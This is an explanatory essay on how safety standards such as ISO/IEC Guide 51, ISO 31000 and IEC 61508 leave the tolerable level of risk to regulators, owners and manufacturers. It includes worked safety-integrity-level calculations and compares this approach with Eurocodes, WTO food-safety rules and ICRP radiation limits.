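# Why safety standards leave the tolerable-risk level to regulators and manufacturers

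## What is tolerable risk, and what does a safety standard do?

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. No machine, medicine or vehicle is free of risk, so whoever designs or approves one needs some idea of how much may remain. A safety standard is a technical document in which a committee explains how to find and reduce the dangers in a product or process.

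The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, publish many safety standards. Their common vocabulary is in a short guide for people who draft standards, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. *Safety aspects* defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a particular setting, "based on the current values of society". The guide doesn't specify that level, so a committee can follow it faithfully and publish a complete method for making things safe without stating how many injuries are tolerable.

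Someone has to set the tolerable level of risk, because an engineer who has estimated the risk of a saw or a signalling system needs something to compare the estimate with. The standards committee, the lawmaker, the regulator or the manufacturer may set it, depending on the kind of standard and the relevant law.

### Committees, regulators and manufacturers

The International Trade Centre's *International standards* gives the usual definition of a standard, a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. ISO, one such body, is a federation of national standards organisations, and its technical committees draft the standards. Any national member interested in a subject can send representatives. According to ISO's listing, the risk management committee has 62 participating members and 25 observers, and it exchanges documents with outside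 bodies including the Society for Risk Analysis and the International Federation of Accountants.

ANSI/ASSP's *Risk Management* (2018), the US edition of ISO's general guideline on managing risk, ISO 31000, defines consensus in American practice as "much more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity" among the interests that a standard directly affects. The group behind that edition had members from insurers, risk consultancies, universities, professional societies, Google, Oracle and Pfizer. Regulators can sit on such committees too. The national committee behind Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2020), an identical edition of ISO 31000, included the country's drug regulator and medical device authority, alongside employers, engineers and manufacturers.

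The roles are more distinct outside standards committees. Legislators pass laws. The *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023), from the ISO and IEC joint committee on information technology, says that regulators define and apply regulations and use standards to support them. Manufacturers design the product and apply the standard, and under many standards they also assess the risk.

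### The vocabulary of Guide 51

A joint working group of ISO's committee on consumer policy and IEC's advisory committee on safety developed Guide 51. The third edition was published in 2014. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014) described it as a useful reference for regulators and manufacturers as well as drafters. The 2014 edition is still in use. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), which covers people and machines working side by side, cites it as an essential reference.

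The definitions of safety and tolerable risk depend on several other terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the blade of a lawnmower. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be, so the same blade can be a large risk or a small one. The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether something goes wrong while they are exposed, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm. ISO/IEC give no formula for combining probability and severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. Every product contains hazards, so some risk always remains.

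For this reason, ISO/IEC advise drafters to use the word "safe" sparingly, because the public tends to take it as a promise of no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

The wording of the key definition has changed. The 1990 edition referred to freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm". The 1999 edition defined tolerable risk as a "risk which is accepted", wording that remains in the IEC's online vocabulary (Electropedia, *tolerable risk*, 2013). The 2014 edition refers instead to a "level of risk", which implies an amount but doesn't specify it. ISO/IEC also treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, which not every field does. *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51* (Billarand, 2021) compares the ISO/IEC approach with a radiation-protection model in which tolerable risks lie below a limit but still call for further reduction, and only the risk left after that reduction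 counts as acceptable.

### The loop

The method in clause 6.1 of the guide is a cycle of assessing and reducing risk. Suppose a company is designing a ride-on lawnmower. It first identifies the likely users and anyone else the machine could affect, paying particular attention to vulnerable people, such as an elderly owner or children who play in the garden. It then sets out the intended use, cutting grass, and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as driving across a bank that is too steep or giving a child a ride. Next it looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, including the blade, a roll-over, the fuel and the sharp edges a mechanic may touch during maintenance.

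For each hazard, the company estimates the risk and evaluates it, which means deciding whether it exceeds the tolerable level. One permitted way to decide is to compare the product with similar ones. If the risk is too high, the company reduces it and repeats these steps until the risk is tolerable.

ISO/IEC fix the order in which to try the reductions:

1. Change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, for example with a lower and wider mower that is harder to tip over.
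2. Add guards and protective devices, such as a cover around the blade.
3. Give users information, in warnings and instructions.

Design comes first because even good guards fail or get removed, and people do not always follow the manual. Each change also needs its own check, since a measure against one risk can create another. For example, a heavy guard might upset the mower's balance.

At the evaluation step, the company uses the tolerable level to decide whether it can stop reducing the risk. Tests can show the angle at which the mower tips, but not whether one fatal roll-over in so many million hours of mowing is rare enough.

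### What determines the tolerable level

Clause 6.2 is where a reader might expect the answer. According to ISO/IEC, four things can determine tolerable risk:

- the current values of society;
- the search for the best balance between absolute safety, as an ideal, and what is achievable;
- the demands that the product or system has to meet;
- "factors such as suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness".

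None of these is a number. The first repeats the definition. The others bring in feasibility, function and cost, which can conflict with the first. For example, parents may want a mower that cannot injure a child, whatever it costs, while a cheaper machine with a warning label might be more cost-effective. ISO/IEC do not rank the four, say how to trade one against another, or name anyone to weigh them.

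When Billarand presented the list to radiation-protection specialists, he added a remark beside the second item: "not a single value !" His example of what "in a given context" can mean came from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The number of people exposed to a carcinogen affects how strictly the agency regulates it, so one pollutant can have different limits in different places. He contrasted this with a British scale from the 1980s that gives yearly probabilities of death for workers and for the public. Tolerable risk can therefore be put into numbers, but these came from a regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

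ISO/IEC also call for a review of the tolerable level of risk whenever new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction economically feasible. A risk that was tolerable in a 1990 mower may no longer be tolerable once a cheap sensor can stop the blade.

### Who goes round the loop

Under the same guide, however, drafters "shall" apply risk reduction measures "to achieve a tolerable risk level". In its Guides, IEC reserves "shall" for requirements that bind its own committees. A committee must therefore reach a level that nobody has given it. How it does so depends on a choice that ISO/IEC call the critical issue for drafters: whether the committee does the risk assessment itself or leaves it to the standard's users.

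A committee that does the assessment itself produces a product standard. It studies the known hazards of one kind of product, chooses measures it thinks sufficient, and writes them as requirements that a laboratory can check. The guide's example is a rule that a machine travelling at 20 km/h must stop within "x metres". A committee that replaces the x with a figure takes a position on tolerable risk, even if the standard never states a probability of injury. The manufacturer then only has to pass the test.

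The alternative is a process standard, which sets out how to manage risk and leaves the user of the standard to do it. ISO/IEC give ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices as examples, and IEC 61508 for electronic protective systems works the same way. The manufacturer finds the hazards, estimates the risks and must supply a risk acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether an estimated risk is tolerable. The two kinds of standard differ partly because process standards cover a wider range of products. A committee writing a standard for lawnmowers knows the hazards in advance, but one writing for all machinery can't know the hazards of machines not yet designed.

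### ISO 31000 and the organisation's own risk

ISO 31000 is a process standard that applies to any organisation and any type of risk. It defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A bank's exposure to exchange rates is a risk in this sense, and so is the chance that a new product sells better than expected.

Under clause 6.3.4 of the text reproduced by Standards Malaysia, the organisation should specify the amount and type of risk it may take in relation to its objectives. Its risk criteria should reflect its own "values, objectives and resources". The options for dealing with a risk include "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity", which has no equivalent in Guide 51.

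Such criteria take many forms. *Risk criteria* (2017), by the risk and certification company DNV, lists matrices of frequency against severity, limits on one person's chance of death, limits on deaths across a whole population, cost-benefit tests, and rules in words. DNV concludes that the figures express an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. *Risk assessment process*, an open textbook chapter from CAUL OER Collective, gives the example of a retailer that refuses clothing from any overseas factory without an acceptable fire safety certificate. The chapter also notes that boards sometimes avoid stating any criteria because they fear that, after an accident, someone will quote the sentence in which they accepted a given level of harm.

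The difference between ISO 31000 and Guide 51 matters most when the people at risk are outside the organisation. Suppose a company stores a toxic chemical near a town. Under Guide 51, an injury to a neighbour is harm, whatever it costs the company, and the test is what society accepts. Under ISO 31000, the injury counts through its effect on the company's objectives, such as compensation, a lost licence, a damaged reputation, or a breach of the company's own commitment to hurt nobody. A conscientious company will often reach the same decision under either approach. The decisions differ when the company would keep the savings from a cheaper tank while the neighbours would bear most of the loss from a leak.

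Under ISO 31000, organisations should take account of their legal obligations and of stakeholders' views, and anyone affected by a decision is a stakeholder. But the organisation still weighs those views and sets the criterion. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, made the same distinction when it looked at standards to support the EU's AI Act. It said that managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals, which the Act requires. Some companies also separate the two. Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* defines the mining company's appetite for risk by its objectives, but requires managers to reduce health and safety risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

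ISO is revising the guideline. *Risk management*, the project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), records that a committee draft went out for study and ballot on 7 January 2026. The 2018 edition remains the published version until the new text replaces it.

### When a voluntary standard becomes law

These standards are not binding in themselves. ANSI/ASSP state that the use of American standards is "completely voluntary" and that anyone may make and sell products that do not conform to them. ISO says the same of its own standards, and adds that national laws take precedence over them. It also forbids drafters to include an explicit requirement to comply with the law. Standards Malaysia warns users that complying with a standard does not in itself give immunity from legal obligations.

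A standard gains legal force when a lawmaker or regulator refers to it. ISO and IEC describe this as a way of drafting regulations that refer to a standard instead of stating detailed technical requirements. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, as recorded on openparliament.ca, that a technical committee writes the standard, and regulators who later see a health or safety problem with a product may incorporate it in their rules. Compliance with the standard then sometimes becomes compulsory, but elsewhere it only creates a presumption that the manufacturer has complied with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this "presumption of conformity" as a source of legal certainty for companies.

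A regulation that cites a standard can give legal force only to what the standard contains. If it cites a product standard that specifies a stopping distance, the distance the committee chose becomes part of the law. If it cites a process standard, the manufacturer must follow the standard's cycle of assessing and reducing risk, but the law still contains no tolerable-risk level unless the legislator or regulator sets one.

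## How can a standard work without naming a risk level?

A process standard can work without naming a tolerable-risk level if the user supplies one. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people, such as the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. It gives a method for designing a system to meet the user's figure. The standard contains many probabilities, but none limits how often people may be harmed.

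The second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) is still in force, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third. Part 1 sets out the general requirements (in draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). Part 5 gives examples of how to choose a level of reliability. IEC (2025) lists only editorial changes to Part 5, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. One aim of the series is to help other committees write standards for particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for chemical and other process plants.

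### From a hazard to a design

In a hypothetical plant, a pump feeds liquid into a pressure vessel. If the pressure gets too high, the vessel bursts and kills a worker nearby. The owner wants a protective function made up of a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve that cuts off the feed.

Brown, then at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, described the method in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (2000). Engineers begin with the vessel and its ordinary controls, ignoring every protective device. For each hazard, they estimate how severe the accident would be and how often it would happen. They typically use a fault tree, a diagram tracing an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose they estimate 0.01 bursts a year, or one per century.

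IEC 61508 does not allow a company to assume that its ordinary control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years, unless the system itself meets the standard. Without this limit, a company could claim that its controls were excellent and that it therefore needed less protection.

The engineers now need a tolerable frequency for the same accident, and the owner has to supply it. Suppose the owner chooses 5 in 100,000 a year, or one burst in 20,000 years.

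The next step is a division. The function acts only when the pressure gets too high, an event that engineers call a demand. A burst then happens only if the function fails, so:

frequency with the function = probability of failure on demand × frequency without the function

The highest failure probability that the owner can allow is therefore:

tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the function = 0.00005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.005

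The function may fail at most once in 200 demands, so it must reduce the risk by a factor of 200. The severity of the accident cancels out of this factor because the valve makes a burst rarer but no less deadly.

The engineers then look up the result. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and for functions that act on demand, less than once a year, Brown gives these ranges:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
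|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

A probability of 0.005 falls in SIL 2, but so does a probability of 0.009. With a function that fails that often, the vessel would burst 9 times in 100,000 years, nearly twice the owner's limit. The specification therefore needs to include the probability as well as the SIL.

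The electronics don't have to provide all of the protection. If the owner also fits a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, the electronic function only has to provide the remaining factor of 20, and SIL 1 is enough. The two layers must be independent, because a single fault that disabled both would cancel the valve's factor of ten.

The SIL then determines how strict the design requirements are. For hardware that wears out or breaks at random, engineers can calculate whether a design is good enough. They commonly approximate the average probability of failure on demand as half the dangerous failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. If the sensor, logic unit and valve together fail dangerously once in 100 years, and staff test them every year, the average probability is 0.005. More frequent tests or a second valve would lower it.

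Mistakes in the software or the specification are harder to quantify, because every copy of the equipment has the same fault. IEC accepts that nobody can, in general, put a probability on such failures. It instead requires techniques for avoiding and controlling them, which become more rigorous as the SIL rises. A company that has met all the requirements may then claim the target probability. The 0.005 therefore comes partly from calculation and partly from credit for following the procedure.

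### One grade for each factor of ten

If the owner had chosen a tolerable frequency of 5 in a million a year, the vessel, the pump and the fault tree would be the same, but the division would give 0.000005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0005, and the function would have to be SIL 3. It would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so the owner would need better components, more frequent tests or duplicate equipment, and would have to follow stricter rules for the software.

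Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so a tenfold change in the tolerable frequency changes the required SIL by one. The difference is hard to picture for a single plant, because its owner would not expect to see a burst at either frequency. Across 1,000 such plants, there would be a burst every 20 years on average at the first frequency and every 200 years at the second.

The owner's figure applies even more directly to functions that operate continuously or act more than once a year. Brown's example is a control loop that must keep a temperature below a limit at all times. There is no separate demand rate to divide by, so the tolerable accident frequency becomes the limit on the function's own dangerous failures, measured per hour instead of per demand.

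### What IEC 61508 has on the tolerable frequency

In a note to the introduction of Part 1, IEC states that the document does not specify the safety integrity level (SIL) for any safety function, "nor does it mandate how the safety integrity level is determined". One reason, given in the scope clause, is that the choice of SIL must be based on detailed knowledge of the sector. Brown wrote that the standard gives no specific guidance on what might be a tolerable risk. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, a help page from a maker of control equipment, gives the same answer to customers who want to know what their application needs.

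Annex A of Part 5 comes closest to naming who decides. IEC makes the figure depend on the law of the country where the equipment operates and on criteria set by the user organisation, which in the example is the company that owns the vessel. The annex also lists inputs to the decision:

- the law;
- guidelines from the safety regulator;
- discussions and agreements between the parties involved;
- industry standards and guidelines;
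- international agreements;
- independent expert advice.

It adds that the views of the people exposed to the hazard will be important. This list, like the one in Guide 51, has no order of priority. Brown's list from 2000 is almost identical but adds "individual and societal concerns".

The annex also leaves other choices to the user. A company usually sets one target for employees and a lower one for the public. The employee target covers all the risks the most exposed person faces at work, so someone has to divide it among the hazards. Suppose the owner allows that person a total risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the owner allots half of that to the vessel, the vessel's tolerable frequency is 5 in 100,000 a year. If the owner allots a twentieth, it is 5 in a million. The same corporate target can therefore lead to SIL 2 or SIL 3, depending on the split, and IEC suggests only that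 experience of similar facilities can usually settle the split.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, companies often draw a line on a graph to set how often accidents with a given number of deaths may happen. The slope of the line depends on how averse the company is to large accidents.

All the annexes of Part 5 are informative, so they explain and illustrate without adding requirements. They contain example figures, including a sample classification of accidents by risk, but IEC describes the annexes as simplified illustrations that "do not provide a definitive account". A company that copied its tolerable frequency from an example would be using a number that the committee never proposed as a limit.

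### Where companies get their figures

Jones and Frank (2009), in *Choosing Appropriate Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria*, found that companies in the process industries choose their risk criteria in two main ways. Some follow precedents from regulators, such as the Dutch authorities or the Health and Safety Executive, and others develop "home grown" criteria from their own judgement.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of a joint group of British regulators and fuel companies, gives an example of a regulator's figures. Its grid covers a single accident scenario, an explosion after a petrol tank overflows. If the explosion would kill one person, a frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year is broadly acceptable, and a frequency between that and 1 in 10,000 a year is tolerable only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If it would kill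 between 11 and 50 people, the frequency must be below 1 in 10 million a year to be broadly acceptable.

Companies that use such a grid still have decisions to make. Both of the vessel owner's figures would be allowed for a single death, 5 in a million as broadly acceptable and 5 in 100,000 as tolerable if the risk is ALARP. The group reported that Britain had no agreed "broadly acceptable" figure for the combined risk of many deaths from a whole site. Each site has to make its own assessment and agree it with the authorities.

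Many companies now need a figure for each scenario because they use layer of protection analysis, a simplified calculation that multiplies the frequency of an event that could lead to an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. Chastain (2010), of Eastman Chemical, wrote in *Ensuring Consistency of Corporate Risk Criteria* that the spread of the method had greatly increased the need for criteria that apply to one cause and one consequence. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) includes an appendix of industry risk criteria in its book on the method.

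The best evidence of what companies do when a standard leaves the risk level to them comes from British fuel depots. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot, operators sent the regulator their analyses of tank overfilling. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*, collected 15 of these and examined seven in detail.

The analysis from an operator identified as Company D shows how the method works. The company estimated that errors and faults would cause about 0.0019 overfills a year. It multiplied this by the probabilities that nobody would notice the overflow (0.9), that the vapour would ignite (0.4), that someone would be in the area (0.1) and that the person would die (1.0). The result was about 7 deaths in 100,000 years. Accounting for the alarms and the operators who respond to them reduced this to 1.3 in 100,000 years.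 The company's target was 1 in a million years, so it needed a further safety function with a failure probability of at most 0.076, which falls within SIL 1. The consultant recommended SIL 2, probably to allow for uncertain data.

Thirteen of the 15 analyses used a target of 1 in a million a year. One used 1 in 100,000 and another 3 in 100,000. With a target of 3 in 100,000, Company D's tank would have needed no new function.

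The targets are less comparable than they look, however. Company D applied its figure to environmental, financial and safety risks together, and the reviewers could not tell whether it covered one tank or the whole site. Several other companies did not state what the risk was, or who bore it. *Issues in Setting and Using Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2013) describes this as a general problem: a figure means little unless the company specifies whether it applies to a scenario, an event or a whole process, and to an individual or a group.

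### Two plants that comply and accept different risks

In one version of the invented plant, the owner accepts 5 bursts in 100,000 years and fits a SIL 2 function. In the other, the owner accepts 5 in a million years and fits a SIL 3 function. Both owners can conform to IEC 61508, because under Part 1 a company conforms by demonstrating that it has met the relevant requirements to the required criteria, such as the SIL. An assessor who thinks the first owner's figure is too high will find no number in the standard to support the objection, although national law or a sector's own rules may contain one.

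Company F assessed an overfill of kerosene that could kill one person. It used a target of 3 in 100,000, apparently taken from company guidance on accidents that kill between one and ten people. By its calculation, an added device could fail about one time in five and still meet the target. That is less than SIL 1 requires, and the company recommended no new protection. Chambers and colleagues suggested that 1 in a million might be more appropriate for a single death. With that target, the same calculation allows a failure probability of only about 0.007, so the tank needs a SIL 2 function.

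The review shows companies choosing different targets under a shared method, which is weaker evidence than two certified plants with different risks would be. The reviewers did not endorse any of the targets, and the companies generally did not claim that their existing equipment met IEC 61511, the standard for their sector. The review also found other errors in Company F's analysis, so the target was only part of the problem there. The company later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

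Errors in the estimated accident frequency can change the SIL as much as the target can. Company B's consultant calculated that its petrol tank needed a SIL 2 function, but when the reviewers replaced some of the inputs with values they thought more realistic, the answer was SIL 3. They could argue from evidence that an ignition probability of 0.09 was too low, because large vapour clouds usually ignite. Company C set a target of 1 in 100,000 for an explosion that might kill 50 people off the site. The reviewers could object that the company had not justified this target and that the risk to the wider public needed separate treatment, but data on ignition would not have settled how many deaths to accept.

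### What a SIL measures

IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system performs its functions satisfactorily under stated conditions and for a stated time. The definition does not mention harm. Estimating risk from a safety integrity level (SIL) also requires knowing how often the function has to act and what happens when it fails. People sometimes read a SIL as a safety rating for a plant, but a plant with a SIL 3 function is not necessarily safer than one with a SIL 2 function.

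Suppose two vessels have identical SIL 2 functions, each with a failure probability of 0.005. Without protection, the first would burst 0.01 times a year and the second, which has poorer controls, would burst 0.5 times a year. With the functions in place, the first would burst 5 times in 100,000 years and the second 250 times. If the second vessel also stands beside a busy canteen, each burst could kill dozens of people, and the SIL would still be the same. The owner of the second vessel should have specified a higher grade, but an inspector would discover this from the hazard analysis and the tolerable frequency, not from the equipment's rating.

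The same applies to the limits that IEC did put into the standard. Nobody may claim a failure probability below 0.00001 on demand for a single electronic safety system, or fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours for one that works continuously. IEC says these figures are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. An owner who needs to reduce risk further has to add another kind of protection or change the process.

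Each SIL also applies to a single function, while a worker is exposed to every hazard on the site. If someone works among twelve vessels like the first one, and any burst would be fatal, their yearly risk of death is 12 × 0.00005, or about 1 in 1,700, even though all twelve functions meet their targets.

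## Why do standards bodies decline to fix the level?

ISO and IEC give their reasons mostly in passing, in introductions, notes and policy papers. They cite differences between societies and settings, and the role of governments. Other explanations are inferences from how committees work. Members may be unable to agree on a figure, a published figure might invite lawsuits, and having no figure may suit manufacturers.

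### Evaluating risk and judging safety

The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), contains the fullest explanation. Its introduction distinguishes evaluating a risk from judging safety. Evaluating a risk means estimating how probable the harm is and how serious the injury would be, which ISO/IEC called "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety means deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which ISO/IEC linked to the "socio-economic and educational background of the society concerned" and to whether a better design or manufacturing process could make the product safer. Two countries could have the same data on how many people lose a toe to lawnmowers each year and still disagree about whether that number is acceptable.

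The distinction is older than the guide. *Public safety*, a 1976 Physics Today editorial by Harold Davis, summarised William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk*, which was based on a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. According to Davis, scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety, and the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

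ISO/IEC did not go as far as Davis. Under clause 5 of the 1990 edition, the committee itself should identify the hazards, evaluate the risks and "judge the level of safety required". The introduction had tied that judgment to society, but ISO/IEC did not explain how the committee should find out what society accepts.

In the 1999 edition, ISO/IEC omitted the passage on scientific activity and described tolerable risk as the result of a search for balance, with factors including "benefit to the user", cost effectiveness and the "conventions of the society concerned". The 2014 edition no longer lists benefit to the user and puts the current values of society first. All three editions make the tolerable level depend on society, but only the first presents risk estimation as pure science, a description that critics of risk assessment dispute.

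### The reasons that ISO and IEC state

The oldest stated reason is that values differ between societies and change over time. Change over time is a weak argument against publishing a figure, because committees revise their standards. IEC already publishes limits on the reliability that anyone may claim for a protective system, based on what is currently achievable. Differences between societies are harder to address, because revising a figure cannot make it right for two countries that disagree.

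A related reason is that one text has to cover many cases. In both the 1990 and 1999 editions of Guide 51, ISO/IEC wrote that safety problems differ and that nobody could write precise provisions for every case. This explains why the guide, which applies to everything from helmets to chemical plants, gives no figure for tolerable risk. The reason is less convincing for committees that write about a single product, and these committees do set stopping distances and temperature limits.

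The setting also matters because, as ISO/IEC point out in a note to the 2014 edition, employers can often control risks through training, procedures and protective equipment that may be missing at home or in public places. A committee might therefore accept a hazard in a mower for professional gardeners that it would want designers to remove from a home model. The note does not address how much risk people would accept, however.

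In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that two risks of the same size need not be equally acceptable, because it matters who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose a mower exposes the contractor who earns a living with it and a child next door to the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 100,000. A single limit would treat the two risks alike, even though the contractor is paid and can change jobs, while the child gets nothing from the arrangement.

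Differences in setting and benefit are a good argument against a single number, but a committee could publish several. Companies that use IEC 61508 commonly set one risk target for employees and a lower one for the public. Setting several figures would take the committee longer, and someone would still have to choose each one.

The remaining stated reason is authority. In a paper on private standards, ISO says that governments establish public policy, and that ISO and IEC standards are meant to support that policy, not to establish or drive it. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 is consistent with this view. Its long list of the knowledge a committee should assemble includes injury statistics, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and legal requirements, but not evidence of how much risk the public is willing to accept.

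Still, committees influence policy whether they seek to or not. In 1990, ISO/IEC told them to give priority to safety requirements that could become part of government regulations. A committee that chooses a stopping distance knowing that a regulator may make it compulsory is doing some of the regulator's work. ISO has also published standards on openly political subjects. *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* (2011) examines how one of them affects public policy and democracy, and reports fears that small producers could suffer if they cannot meet the standard's guidance.

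### Eurocodes: a default that each state can change

The Eurocodes, the European standards for designing buildings and other structures, contain figures but leave governments in control of the safety level. According to the European Commission, the choice of that level "is, and remains, within the competence of the Member States".

The common text leaves gaps, called nationally determined parameters, where each country chooses a value, a class or a calculation method. The country's standards organisation publishes these choices in a national annex. Some choices reflect snow or wind, and others reflect the level of protection the country wants. The gaps come with recommended values, and since 2003 the European Commission has advised states to depart from them only where geography, geology, climate or a specific level of protection makes it necessary.

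Many of these parameters are safety factors. An engineer multiplies the expected load by a factor greater than one and checks that the structure would still hold. Tekla's *Nationally Determined Parameters (Eurocode)*, a help page for structural design software, lists a recommended value of 1.10 for one factor on permanent loads. Britain, Ireland, Singapore and Malaysia use 1.10, and Norway uses 1.2. For a permanent load of 100 tonnes, an engineer would allow for 110 tonnes in Britain and 120 in Norway. Neither country's annex has to state a tolerable number of collapses, but the higher factor makes a collapse less likely.

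Markova, Sousa and colleagues, in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, calculated what these choices meant in 20 countries for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls. They measured the result with a reliability index, written β, which engineers convert into a probability of failure:

probability of failure = Φ(−β)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a higher index means a safer structure. The indices ranged from 2.9 to 6.8, corresponding to nominal failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. The lowest was for a Latvian slab of steel and concrete in a building such as a church or cinema, and the highest was for a British masonry wall in a sports facility.

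That range exaggerates the disagreement between countries, because it mixes different materials, uses and calculation methods. A whole structure is also normally more reliable than one of its parts. For the most common kinds of building, the results matched the reliability that the Eurocodes recommend. But some national choices led to results below the targets of CEN, the European standards body that publishes the Eurocodes. Markova and colleagues wanted further study of these choices and of some values that CEN itself recommends.

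Each state must also choose one of three versions of the Eurocode safety concept. Sørensen, a structural engineer at Aalborg University, assessed whether designs that follow these versions meet the reliability criterion. He wrote that a second generation of the Eurocodes would appear by 2026.

The Eurocodes therefore weaken the argument that a text for many countries cannot contain figures, but they depend on conditions that ISO cannot take for granted. Each government or its standards organisation has to fill the gaps in a national annex, and without one, a country's engineers would have no national choice to apply. By the time of the Commission's inquiry in 2014 and 2015, 23 EU countries and Norway had implemented the standards.

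### Food safety: governments write the standards and still keep the level

The same split exists in trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers food safety and animal and plant health. Its main reference for food is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization. According to FAO and the WTO, governments themselves establish food standards through Codex.

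The agreement, reprinted in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, defines the "appropriate level" of protection as the level that the country adopting a measure considers appropriate. A note adds that many countries call this the "acceptable level of risk". This is close to what Guide 51 calls tolerable risk, except that the treaty specifies who sets the level.

Suppose Codex sets a limit for a pesticide residue on apples. If a country adopts that limit, its rule is presumed to comply with the agreement. The country may set a limit five times lower, but only with a scientific justification or as a result of the level of protection it has chosen under the agreement's procedures, which require a risk assessment. It must also avoid arbitrary differences between the levels it applies in different situations if they lead to discrimination or hidden protection for its own farmers.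 The limit must not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires.

An exporter can therefore challenge the evidence or the consistency of the rule more easily than the country's wish for a low risk. Victor, in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, says this gives countries wide latitude to deviate from international standards. Teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) reproduces an explanation of the agreement's purpose, which is to let governments keep their sovereign right to the level of health protection they consider appropriate while preventing them from misusing it. A restriction with no real health purpose can be an effective way to keep out foreign goods.

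Codex complicates ISO's argument about authority. It has a public mandate because its members are governments, yet the treaty still lets each country choose its own level. Governments evidently want to make this choice themselves rather than leave it to other governments or private committees. They keep the choice even though Codex does more than write methods. It also sets limits for residues and contaminants, and each limit implies some level of protection, which a country can accept as a default.

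For other products, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade works similarly. Its preamble says that no country should be prevented from protecting health "at the levels it considers appropriate". But governments should base technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though others can rebut this. If an ISO committee published a tolerable-risk level for mowers, a government with a stricter rule might have to explain the difference to its trading partners. National delegations therefore have a practical reason to be cautious about putting figures in standards.

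### Radiation: a private body that recommends numbers

Unlike ISO and IEC, which avoid setting a tolerable level of risk, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits on the radiation dose that people may receive. It does so without a government mandate. ICRP's *Governance* describes the body as an independent charity, registered in England and Wales, with a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries. Its commission and committee members are volunteers elected for four-year terms, and its Main Commission approves every report.

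For workers, ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year, and no more than 50 in any single year. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. *International Framework Comparison*, a table by ORSIF, a group concerned with radiation safety for hospital staff, lists the same average in the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards and a limit of 20 millisieverts a year in EU law. ICRP reports that most countries' laws closely follow its recommendations.

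ICRP bases its system, including these limits, on both radiation science and value judgments, which take account of societal expectations, ethics and experience. An older document, *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, argues that people who want the benefits of radiation must accept some risk, so they should limit the dose to a level at which the assumed risk is acceptable to the individual and to society in view of those benefits. In setting the limits, ICRP's experts make the kind of judgment that Davis wanted to leave to the public or its representatives.

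ICRP can set a limit more easily than an ISO committee can. It deals with one hazard, and it can express exposure in one unit whether the source is a hospital scanner or a reactor. Its members are experts rather than national delegates who must protect their countries' positions. It also leaves national bodies to write the regulations, so a government that dislikes a limit can ignore it.

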